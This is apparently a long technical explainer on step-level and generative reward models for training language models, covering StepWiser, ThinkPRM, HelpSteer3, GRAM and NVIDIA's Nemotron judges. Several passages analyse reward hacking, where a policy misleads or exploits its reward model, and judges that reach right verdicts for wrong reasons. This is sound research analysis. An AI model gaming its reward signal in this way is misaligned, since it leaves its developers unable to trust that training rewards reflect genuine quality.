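To label a chunk, the policy writes 16 continuations from the end of it. Besides Math-Shepherd's hard label, which needs only one success, Xiong and colleagues tried two labels that depend on how the chunk changed the success rate. If q_before and q_after are the success rates before and after the chunk, then

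ratio label = good if q_after / q_before > γ, otherwise bad

best-of-four label = good if q_after + α × [(1 − q_before)⁴ − (1 − q_after)⁴] > 0, otherwise bad.

The expression in square brackets is the change in the chance that at least one of four continuations succeeds. For the larger model, the team set γ to 0.7 and α to 0.8.

In the fraction problem, the mistaken step 5x = 6x − 7 could be one chunk. If 14 of 16 continuations started before it succeed, and 2 of 16 started after it do, the success rate falls from 0.875 to 0.125.

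| Label | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.125 > 0 | Good |
| Ratio label | 0.125 / 0.875 = 0.14 | Bad |
| Best-of-four label | 0.125 + 0.8 × (0.000 − 0.586) = −0.34 | Bad |

Both new labels catch the mistake without a second candidate step for comparison, which rStar-Math's pairs require. But a chunk that lowers the success rate from 60% to 55% still passes under the ratio label, because the ratio is 0.92.

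Sampling error is a bigger problem, because two sets of 16 continuations can easily differ by chance. Suppose a sound chunk leaves the true success rate unchanged at 25%. The ratio label would wrongly reject it about 29% of the time, compared with only 1% for the hard label. At a true success rate of 75%, the ratio label's error falls to about 5%. So the new labels catch more mistakes that the policy can recover from, but they are less reliable on hard problems.

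### Training the judge

The judge receives the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk. It writes an analysis and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". It is trained using GRPO, with four judgements per chunk, each earning a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. With only two possible verdicts, the four judgements often agreed, which gave GRPO no signal to learn from. To keep the judgements varied, the team let each update raise the probability of unlikely tokens further than usual.

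As with DeepSeek-GRM, the reward doesn't depend on the written analysis. In one published example, a girl's maths and science books weigh 2 pounds each, and an earlier part of the solution wrongly assumes that she has two of each. StepWiser rightly accepts the new chunk, which only gives the weight of her English book, but its analysis repeats the false assumption as if the problem had stated it.

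### What reasoning and reinforcement learning each added

Xiong and colleagues trained versions of the judge without the written reasoning, without reinforcement learning, and without either. These are the average ProcessBench scores with ratio labels:

| Judge | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, fine-tuned on labels | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
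| Reasoning first, fine-tuned on selected judgements | 23.1 | – |
| Reasoning first, reinforcement learning (StepWiser) | 36.2 | 60.5 |

For the smaller model, reinforcement learning accounts for almost all of the improvement, and written reasoning adds only 1.9 points. For the larger model, reasoning adds 12.6 points, about as much as reinforcement learning does. A weak model may not reason well enough for its analysis to help. Imitating good judgements did not work as well as reinforcement learning, at least in the smaller model.

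The choice of label also mattered only for the larger model. It scored 53.8 with hard labels, 60.5 with ratio labels and 61.9 with best-of-four labels, while the smaller model's scores were all between 34.8 and 36.2. A majority vote over eight judgements raised the best score to 64.1. That score is higher than the 56.5 Zhang and colleagues measured for a model of similar size trained on PRM800K's human labels, although the two started from different models. It is still far below o1-mini's 87.9.

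StepWiser also needed equal numbers of good and bad chunks in training. Without this balance, the larger model's score fell from 60.5 to 47.9 because it accepted too much, like the models that PRISM tried to correct. It recognised 95.5% of correct GSM8K solutions but found the first mistake in only 42.5% of incorrect ones. The balanced version reached 80.0% and 66.5%.

### Search and training with StepWiser

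In search, the policy writes one chunk at a time. If StepWiser rejects a chunk, the policy discards it and tries again, up to five times. On MATH and another set of 1,000 problems, this raised the larger model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 63.3%. With the best verdict-only judge, accuracy rose to 61.5%, so the written reasoning and reinforcement learning together added about two percentage points.

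The accepted solutions were no longer than usual, but the policy also had to write many chunks that it threw away. With the smaller model, it discarded about 885 tokens per MATH problem and kept 596. StepWiser also had to write an analysis of every attempt. The results don't include majority voting with equal compute, which Singhi and colleagues found hard to beat on a small budget.

To produce training data, the larger policy wrote several solutions to each problem, and StepWiser picked the correct solution with the best chunks. Fine-tuning on these solutions raised accuracy modestly, from 60.1% to 63.0%. Selecting by the final answer alone gave 60.9%, and the best verdict-only judge gave 61.9%. Because the policy never trained directly against StepWiser's verdicts, it had little opportunity to learn to exploit them.

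### ThinkPRM and its 1,000 critiques

StepWiser needed millions of labelled chunks. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer labels by starting from models that had already learned to reason at length. Its judge, ThinkPRM, critiques each step of a solution in turn.

Without further training, such models were unreliable judges. Some tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. A 14-billion-parameter model gave no usable verdict on 13% to 19% of solutions to Olympiad-level problems.

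To make training examples, Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, critique solutions from PRM800K. They kept a critique only if it met three conditions:

- It gave a readable verdict on every step.
- Every verdict matched the human label.
- It was no longer than 4,096 tokens.

They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which contained about 8,000 step labels. About half the critiques were of correct solutions and half were of wrong ones. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model on these critiques took an hour and a half on one GPU and reduced the share of unusable outputs to about 2%.

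The scalar model in the comparison started from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K, but ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. Although ThinkPRM had trained only on mathematics, it also led by 8 points when choosing answers to physics questions and by 4.5 points when choosing programs. Those two leads amount to only about seven of 86 physics questions and nine of 200 programming problems.

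As with GenRM, some of the gain may come from richer training data, because a larger model wrote the critiques. The result is good evidence that a reasoning model needs few human labels to become a useful judge, but weaker evidence that writing a critique is better in itself.

Checking every step's verdict was an important part of the filter. When the team also kept critiques that were right only about the final answer, they had almost twice as many, but the resulting judge was clearly worse at guiding a search.

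After ThinkPRM marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong too. StepWiser may avoid this weakness because it judges each chunk separately, without its earlier verdicts in the input.

### Whether the judge needs step labels at all

Xiong and colleagues also compared StepWiser with RL-Tango, a judge that evaluates each step but learns only from whether its verdict on the final answer is right. StepWiser scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, and RL-Tango scored 43.9. Xiong and colleagues concluded that step labels are a much richer training signal.

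A more recent result weakens that conclusion. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter judges that reason in writing, label each step and then give a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depended only on the final verdict. With just 3,200 labelled solutions, one model's ProcessBench score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 and another's from 60.3 to 85.2. This works because a judge that checks the steps carefully is more likely to be right about the answer, so reinforcement learning reinforces careful checking.

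These judges started from newer models, which scored about as well before training as StepWiser did after it, so the experiment doesn't show that outcome labels are better. The starting model seems to matter a lot. When Fan and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B, from the model family StepWiser used, the model's verdicts on whole solutions kept improving while its step labels got worse late in training. Step labels may be necessary for weaker models but not for those that already check their work well.

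Fan and colleagues' method depended on written reasoning. A version of the first model that gave only labels improved by 0.7 points, while the version that reasoned first improved by 13.9. But the model that gained 25 points at finding mistakes on ProcessBench gained only 0.5 points in best-of-8 answer selection.

### A value critic that reasons

StepWiser's labels estimate how a chunk changes the chance of success. The value critic in PPO predicts that chance directly, usually as a single number produced in one pass. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces this critic with a language model that reads a partial solution, reasons about it and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, where 6 means a 60% chance of success.

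The right prediction depends on which policy will finish the solution. The critic's prompt therefore includes the policy's size and recent success rate, along with an instruction to judge the policy's ability from the partial solution. GPT-5 received the same information but predicted much less accurately than the trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

If v is the prediction and r is the final reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then the critic's own reward is

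1 − (r − v)².

If the true chance of success is 60%, predicting 0.6 earns 0.84 when the solution succeeds and 0.64 when it fails, for an average of 0.76. Always predicting 1 earns an average of 0.60. The critic earns the most on average by predicting the true chance, and it can learn to do so from finished solutions, without the extra continuations that StepWiser's labels need.

Shan and colleagues compared the mean squared error of the two kinds of value critic on four sets of problems, from most to least familiar.

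| Problems | Scalar value critic | Generative value critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, general science | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The advantage is much larger on unfamiliar problems, although it doesn't grow at every step. Squaring the errors exaggerates the improvement. On AIME 2024, the typical error fell from about 23 percentage points to 16.

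The generative critic also improved with size, while scalar critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had similar errors. Shan and colleagues explain this with results from complexity theory, which suggest that some predictions need more sequential steps than a single pass allows. Writing out the reasoning adds steps, though only a limited number in practice.

### The price of judging every step

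The generative value critic writes about 300 tokens for every 120-token segment of a solution, so each round of training takes 2.1 times as much compute as PPO with a scalar value critic and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. Estimating the same values from four continuations per segment would take even more compute, 4.3 times as much as PPO.

An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with this method averaged 51.9% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 50.9% for three runs of PPO and 50.0% for three runs of GRPO. Shan and colleagues describe their method as clearly distinguished from both, but they report only one run of it. Its 0.7-point lead over the best PPO run is smaller than the difference between the best and worst PPO runs. All the methods trained for the same number of steps, so we also can't tell how GRPO would have done with 3.8 times the computing.

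Judging fewer segments would require less computation. Shan and colleagues calculate that making five predictions per solution instead of 33 would reduce it to 2.1 times that of GRPO, but they didn't test how this affects accuracy.

StepWiser uses more compute to label the chunks than to train the judge. Labelling with the larger model took about 14 days on eight GPUs, and reinforcement learning took another five days. A developer does the labelling only once, but the labels describe a particular policy's success rates and become less accurate as that policy changes.

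These designs address some of DeepSeek's reasons for giving up on step rewards better than others. Chunks are a practical definition of a step in short maths solutions, but Xiong and colleagues didn't test them on models that reason at length, like DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions can contain more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each when split at blank lines. Written reasoning makes judgements of correctness more accurate, but StepWiser's labels still measure the chance of success rather than whether a step is correct.

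The value critic protects best against reward hacking, because its predictions never replace the final reward. In Shan and colleagues' version of PPO, a segment's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made just before it, with some normalisation. If the prediction is 0.6 before a mistake and 0.1 after it, and the final answer is wrong, the mistaken segment gets an advantage of −0.6 and the next one −0.1. A policy that misled the critic into predicting 0.9 would gain nothing, since a higher prediction only lowers the advantage of the next segment. StepWiser and ThinkPRM would lack this protection if a developer used their verdicts as rewards.

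## HelpSteer3 and Nemotron 3, scalar and generative models on the same preferences

GenRM and ThinkPRM were trained on critiques written by stronger models, while the scalar models they beat were not. A fairer comparison would train both kinds of model on the same human preferences, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did at NVIDIA in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. NVIDIA has since used a generative reward model, trained partly on the same data, to train its Nemotron 3 language models.

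### The HelpSteer3 preferences

HelpSteer3 contains 40,476 comparisons between two answers to the same request. The requests come from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 language models wrote the answers. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions judged them. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science answers, professional software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge answers in any of the 13 non-English languages.

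Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators had to express at least a slight preference unless they considered both answers invalid. They also rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and explained their preference in one or two sentences. About half of the explanations contain words about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and about a third mention length or detail. Neither the scalar nor the generative reward models learned from the explanations, though STEP-GRM later used them as training targets.

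For each pair, the team kept the three ratings that agreed best and averaged them. If those three differed by more than two points, the team discarded the pair. For example, if four annotators answered +3, +2, +1 and −2, the team would drop the −2 and record +2.

Annotator agreement in the finished dataset is very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, partly because of the filtering. The filter also removes many of the pairs where annotators have lasting differences of taste, which are the pairs a single score represents worst.

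### A loss that gives strong preferences more weight

To make use of the strength ratings, Wang and colleagues trained their scalar models with a scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, m, from 1 to 3:

loss = −m × log σ(r_better − r_worse).

Suppose the better answer scores 1.2 and the worse one 0.2. The loss is 0.313 if annotators slightly preferred the better answer and 0.940 if they considered it much better. A strong preference therefore has the same effect as three copies of a slight one.

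The scaling matters most when comparisons conflict. Suppose answers with bullet points are rated slightly better in two comparisons and much worse in a third, and the reward model has to give all three the same score difference. The ordinary loss would put bullet points ahead by ln(2/1), or 0.693, while the scaled loss would put them behind by ln(3/2), or 0.405.

Earlier work in the HelpSteer series found that scaling the loss worked better than using the ordinary loss or adding an extra margin for strong preferences, as Llama 2 did.

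### Why the comparison isn't clean

The generative models analyse the answers in writing, then give each a helpfulness score and rank the pair. Wang and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, in much the same way as DeepSeek-GRM. Their best generative models scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for the best scalar models. The researchers took this as evidence that writing a critique before scoring is effective.

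But the two kinds of model had different starting points. The scalar models started from Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. The generative ones started from Nemotron Super, a 49-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had made by shrinking Llama 3.3 and training it to reason. The team had first tried to build a generative model on Llama itself, without success. These are the results for models trained on all the HelpSteer3 data:

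| Reward model | Starting model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Llama 3.3 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Generative | Llama 3.3 | 72.5% | 53.4% |
| Generative | Nemotron Super | 82.7% | 75.1% |
| Generative, average of 32 judgements | Nemotron Super | 84.0% | 78.6% |

When both models started from Llama, the scalar model scored 6.0 points higher than the generative one on RM-Bench and 15.5 points higher on JudgeBench. Starting the generative model from Nemotron Super instead raised its scores by 10.2 and 21.7 points. There is no result for a scalar model that starts from Nemotron Super, so we can't tell how much of the generative model's lead comes from its critiques and how much from a starting model that was already better at reasoning.

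The scores by category are consistent with either explanation. On RM-Bench, the generative model built on Nemotron Super scored about nine points higher than the scalar model in both maths and code. The two were practically equal in chat, and the scalar model was slightly ahead in safety.

The result with Llama isn't strong evidence for scalar models either. DeepSeek-GRM was trained to imitate example judgements before reinforcement learning, while Wang and colleagues describe only reinforcement learning. Llama might have become a better judge if it had been trained on such examples first.

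Training on all the data took 3,264 hours on an eight-GPU machine for the generative model and 30 hours for the scalar one. Each written judgement also takes more than 100 times as much computing as a scalar score. Wang and colleagues concluded that generative models were much less practical for reinforcement learning, and they trained policies only with scalar models.

Those policies didn't always improve more when the reward model had a higher benchmark score. The scalar model trained only on the multilingual data had the best RM-Bench score of the scalar models, but training with it raised Llama 3.3's score on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark, from 62.4 to just 69.8. Training with the model built on the English data raised it to 87.0. However, the English run used different prompts and lasted 430 updates instead of 90, so the reward models may not be the main cause of the difference.

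### GRAM and unfamiliar test data

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) at Northeastern University in China made a cleaner comparison in *GRAM*. They trained a scalar model and a generative one from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same 400,000 pairs. The generative model takes both answers and predicts a single token, "A" or "B", for the better one, without writing a critique.

| Model | Familiar pairs | RewardBench | HHH |
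|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Scalar, with an added text-prediction loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The plain scalar model scored 2.5 points higher than the plain generative model on familiar pairs, which come from the same collection as the training data. It scored lower on two tests from outside that collection, by 5.9 points on RewardBench and by 4.3 points on HHH, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The order on each test was the same for a 3-billion-parameter model.

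This agrees with Mahan and colleagues' finding that a model trained to give only a verdict did better on unfamiliar data than a Bradley-Terry model. In both cases the advantage appeared without a critique. Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that a language model overfits easily when it maps each answer directly to a score, and that it is less prone to overfitting when it predicts a token from a longer and more varied input. The second row of the table partly supports this explanation. Training the scalar model to predict text as well as score it made up more than half of its shortfall on RewardBench, but the same change made the 3-billion-parameter model worse.

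The generative model also has the advantage of seeing both answers at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a number with a word. RewardBench is also an imperfect test, and NVIDIA's team had stopped using it, partly because its correct maths answers are boxed and its wrong ones are formatted differently, so a model can sometimes pick the right answer by its format. The HHH results make it less likely that formatting explains the whole difference.

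GRAM itself adds two things to the generative model. Before it sees any preference labels, it learns to write two different answers to each question. It then learns from the labels with "label smoothing", which gives the correct token a target probability of 0.9 instead of 1. If Z_A and Z_B are the model's raw scores for the two tokens and A is the better answer, the loss is

loss = −log σ(Z_A − Z_B) + 0.1 × (Z_A − Z_B).

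The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalises a wide gap between the scores, so the total is lowest when σ(Z_A − Z_B) is 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of 2.20. With the Bradley-Terry loss alone, widening the gap would always lower the loss. This generative model is therefore mathematically similar to the scalar one, except that each score depends on both answers.

Label smoothing alone raised the generative model's RewardBench score by only 0.7 points, so most of GRAM's 5.1-point gain seems to come from the unlabelled stage or from combining the two. That stage also reduces the need for labels. After fine-tuning on 3,000 comparisons of summaries, GRAM ranked 75.6% of summary pairs correctly, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on 92,000.

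### Whether data or form explains the results

NVIDIA's experiments show how much a scalar model's score can change when only its training data changes. All the models in this table started from Llama 3.3:

| Training preferences | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, English data | 79.9% | 73.7% |
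| HelpSteer3, multilingual data | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The best and worst datasets differ by 8.8 points on each benchmark, more than scalar and generative models differ in GRAM's experiments. The data also affects which mistakes a model makes. The English and multilingual models both chose the right answer about 85% of the time when both answers were concise. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one.

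The model trained only on HelpSteer3's code preferences did worse on RM-Bench's code questions than the model trained on all the English data. Annotators were told to consider comments and coding style, while RM-Bench counts only whether the program is correct.

The generative models depended less on the data. Replacing HelpSteer3 with HelpSteer2, which is less than a quarter of the size, lowered the score by 1.0 point on RM-Bench and 3.1 on JudgeBench. Starting from Llama instead of Nemotron Super had a much larger effect.

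Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) is the main counterexample to the idea that generative reward models have overtaken scalar ones. It is a family of small scalar models that led reward-model benchmarks after their developers curated preference data on a large scale. Their success shows that the older design can still lead benchmarks when it is trained on better data. Someone would have to train a generative model on the same data to find out whether it would do even better.

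Skywork-Reward-V2 led the benchmarks but wasn't the best choice for every policy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports results for two policies, one trained with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and one with Athene, another scalar model of the same size. They scored about the same on Arena Hard's difficult prompts (26.4 and 25.4). On creative writing, the Skywork-trained policy scored 50.9 and the Athene-trained policy scored 57.9, a difference larger than the margins of error.

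Data and the starting model explain more of these benchmark results than the choice between a scalar and a generative reward model does. The best evidence that this choice matters is GRAM's result on unfamiliar data, and that result doesn't depend on written critiques.

### Nemotron 3 Nano's judge

Despite the extra compute, NVIDIA switched to a generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025. Nano uses 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token. NVIDIA trained the reward model from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open reasoning model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, was much smaller than its largest policy.

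In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA justifies using a generative reward model by citing work, including DeepSeek-GRM and HelpSteer3, as showing that such models generalise better and so reduce reward hacking. That conclusion is stronger than those two papers support, because they tested generative reward models on benchmarks and never trained a policy against one.

The judge reads a conversation and two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking from 1, meaning the first answer is far better, to 6, meaning the second is. It learned from HelpSteer3, other human preferences and synthetic safety data, using GRPO with this reward:

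reward = −|error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking| − 10 if the format is wrong.

Suppose people scored two answers 4 and 2 and ranked the pair 2.

| Judge's scores | Judge's ranking | Nemotron reward | DeepSeek-GRM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 and 1 | 1 | −3 | +1 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | −6 | −1 |

DeepSeek-GRM's rule rewards the first two judgements equally because both rank the right answer first. Nemotron's reward also penalises the second for exaggerating the difference between the answers. This penalty gives the scores a meaning outside the pair, since a 4 should match what a person would call mostly helpful. Neither reward checks the written reasoning.

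### Sixteen comparisons instead of 120

Nano wrote 16 answers to each prompt during reinforcement learning. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgements per prompt, or 15,360 for a batch of 128 prompts. NVIDIA instead arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which takes 16 judgements per prompt. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, which offsets any bias towards one position. Its reward is the average of its two scores.

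If the judge gives both answers the same helpfulness score, the ranking breaks the tie:

first score = first score + (3.5 − ranking)

second score = second score + (ranking − 3.5).

If both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2, they end up with 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 and 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Here is an invented circle of four answers that includes this tie:

| Comparison | Helpfulness scores | Ranking | Final scores |
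|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 and 4 | 2 | 5.5 and 2.5 |
| B and C | 4 and 3 | 3 | 4 and 3 |
| C and D | 3 and 2 | 3 | 3 and 2 |
| D and A | 2 and 5 | 6 | 2 and 5 |

The rewards for A, B, C and D are 5.25, 3.25, 3 and 2, and their GRPO advantages are +1.59, −0.11, −0.32 and −1.17. Training would slightly discourage B, even though the judge scored it 4 out of 5 both times. Without the tie-break, B's advantage would be +0.65.

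The tie-break can therefore have a large effect. Because the ranking only counts in a tie, two answers tied at 4 with a ranking of 2 end up three points apart, while answers that score 5 and 4 with the same ranking stay one point apart. In a group of 16, a single tie changes the average less, but each answer's reward still depends on which two answers happen to be next to it.

Rewarding answers in this way made Nano's output much longer. Most of the extra length was in the reasoning before the answer. The judge doesn't see this reasoning, so NVIDIA doesn't consider the extra length reward hacking. NVIDIA added a bonus for brevity that depends on the other answers in the group. For example, if three answers follow 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, scaling these lengths from 1 for the shortest to 0 for the longest gives 1, 0.75 and 0. NVIDIA subtracts the average and halves the result,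 so the rewards change by +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29. It applies the same formula to the length of the answers, and gives an extra 0.5 to the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer if their quality is in the top fifth.

The output became 30% shorter during training without loss of accuracy. One weakness of the formula is that it ignores how much the lengths differ. If they range only from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the gap in reward between the shortest and longest outputs is still 0.5.

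### From a circle to a fixed opponent

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the next version of the judge, for a policy with 120 billion parameters. The judge started from the same Qwen3 model but learned to follow principles, which let NVIDIA guide the policy's behaviour on topics such as safety and its own identity. DeepSeek-GRM instead writes its own principles for each question. NVIDIA also used the judge for longer than it had with Nano, which had a separate stage of training on human preferences. Super trained with the judge alongside tasks with checkable answers, then again in a separate final stage.

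Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, kept the circular comparison. NVIDIA dropped it in Nemotron 3.5, released in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes three changes:

- The judge compares every answer with one fixed answer by Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters.
- It scores each answer on several rubrics, and the average replaces the single overall score.
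- Its own training includes a penalty for long reasoning.

With a fixed reference, every answer to a prompt is compared with the same text, so its place in the circle no longer affects its score. Each answer still needs one comparison. Mahan and colleagues had already suggested this in 2024. GRAM also scores a single answer by its probability of beating a reference, averaged over both orders. *R-Align* (2026) describes a similar set-up that limits how much longer an answer can be than the reference.

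Once the policy's answers are nearly always better than Gemma's fixed reference answers, winning no longer distinguishes a good answer from an excellent one. Averaging scores from several rubrics should help, because two answers that both win can still differ in qualities such as clarity.

The penalty on the length of the judge's reasoning addresses the extra computation that Wang and colleagues warned about. NVIDIA reports that shorter judgements, together with a technique for generating several tokens at once, made training substantially faster. It gives no figures for how the penalty affected the judge's accuracy.

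NVIDIA used this judge to train an "alignment teacher", a copy of the policy that specialises in chat. The final model then learned from this teacher and from others that specialise in areas such as coding and vision.

Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of comparisons on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, up from 34.3% for the larger Ultra. But NVIDIA also used an internal chat benchmark to evaluate the teacher during development. The two models were about equal, at 1420 ± 12 and 1426 ± 7, in a public ranking based on people's votes and adjusted for style. Matching Ultra is still impressive, because Super uses less than a quarter as many parameters per token. But NVIDIA changed much more than the judge and doesn't describe a run with a scalar reward model, so we can't tell whether written judgements caused the gain. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V4 doesn't settle that question either.

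Nemotron 3.5 still uses the circular comparison elsewhere, along with the Bradley-Terry formula. For hard tasks, several copies of the model work separately, and the same model then judges which attempt is best. It reads two attempts together and gives each a score R between 0 and 1, averaged over three criteria and both orders of the pair. The probability that attempt i is better than attempt j is σ(R_i − R_j). Since the scores can differ by at most 1, this probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

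The first round compares the attempts in a circle. The second compares the two with the highest average probability against all the others, and the attempt with the best average over both rounds wins. With five attempts per task, this raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 62.7% to 71.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, choosing among three attempts added only 1.1 points.

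## STEP-GRM, which checks the critique as well as the verdict

DeepSeek-GRM, StepWiser and Nemotron's judge all learn from rewards that don't depend on the written critique. This is risky when a judge chooses between two answers, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose a judge finds the real difference between the answers in 40% of pairs and guesses in the rest. It will be right in 70% of pairs, and 43% of those correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. A reward for the verdict reinforces the critiques behind those guesses as strongly as the sound ones.

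### Right verdicts with bad reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A judge called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The annotator also preferred the first, but because the second was inaccurate and put too much weight on the king's weakness.

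The team measured how often this happens using the explanations that HelpSteer3's annotators wrote for their preferences. A language model extracts the core arguments from the annotator's explanation and from the judge's critique, then computes an F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's arguments that the annotator also made and the share of the annotator's arguments that the judge also made. A critique counts as sound if it scores above 0.5.

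By this standard, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model.

The human explanations make the check much more reliable. On 49 critiques that the team had labelled, GPT-5-mini classified 42 correctly by comparing arguments, but only 24 when it judged directly whether the critique was right. However, the threshold penalizes judges that make more arguments than the annotator did. If the annotator makes one core argument and the judge adds two other valid ones to it, the F1 score is exactly 0.5 and the critique counts as flawed. HelpSteer3's explanations are only a sentence or two long, so the true share of bad critiques may be lower than measured.

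Wang, Wang and colleagues found almost no such mismatch when models solved MATH problems, which they attribute to the large number of possible answers. The contrast would be smaller on harder problems such as those in Omni-MATH, where about half of the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer contain mistakes.

### Counting the reasons that people gave

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's individual reasons with those people gave. The team used GPT-5 to split HelpSteer3's human explanations into separate, specific points, and kept examples with three to seven points. Each tested model lists its five most important reasons, and another language model matches these one-to-one with the human points. "Rationale consistency" is the average share of human points that the tested model's reasons match.

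In one example, a user asks for adverts of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. Annotators preferred the second of two answers. They noted that the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, while the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer, but o3 identified three of these four faults and o3-mini identified none. Instead, o3-mini praised the emoji and a heading that described the adverts as under 100 characters, without checking their length.

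Among the 19 models, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Even the best models scored only around 0.4. This is hard to interpret because two careful people might also give different reasons, and a model limited to five reasons can't score above 0.71 when the annotators made seven points. The ranking of models is more informative, since it was similar on creative-writing examples labelled by other annotators. Replacing the model that did the matching also hardly changed the scores.

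Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals. Their results don't require such a motive, since a judge that relies on shortcuts would produce the same scores.

They also trained judges on the same data with two different rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a wrong verdict got no reward. The score is higher when the judge's reasons that match people's reasons come early in its list. If people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the score is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16.

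| Judge | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict reward only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Training on the verdict alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons in which the model praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Training with the combined reward almost eliminated such reasons.

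The combined reward also improved the verdicts. Compared with using the verdict reward alone, it raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's JudgeBench score from 70.0% to 79.1% and a 30-billion-parameter judge's from 75.7% to 82.0%. The gains on RM-Bench were two to three points. This is good evidence that annotators' explanations contain useful information missing from their preference labels. The improvement in the reasons mostly didn't carry over to creative writing, where rationale consistency rose by only 0.014 over the untrained model.

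### How STEP-GRM works

Comparing a judge's whole critique with a human one gives the judge a single score for all its reasoning. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasoning into three decisions: which criteria matter, which answer is better on each criterion, and which is better overall. Its judge, STEP-GRM, writes a list of criteria for the request, marks each one "A", "B" or neutral, and then chooses an answer. A criterion can be a hard rule, such as a word limit, or a principle, such as clarity.

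A preference label only checks the last decision. To supervise the other two decisions, the team had Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, write an evaluation in this format for each of about 109,000 preference pairs. They kept the evaluations whose final choice matched the label. They first trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 of these evaluations to teach them the format.

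The team had already trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model, the "probe", to judge one criterion at a time from the request and both answers. The probe doesn't see the other criteria or STEP-GRM's verdicts, so it can't copy those verdicts. The team froze the probe before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't change along with the judge.

Reference criteria guide the choice of what to examine. STEP-GRM first writes an evaluation without seeing them. The same model then computes how likely it would have been to write each token if the reference criteria had been in its prompt. The weight on a token is

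weight = σ(5 × [log P(token with reference) − log P(token without reference)]).

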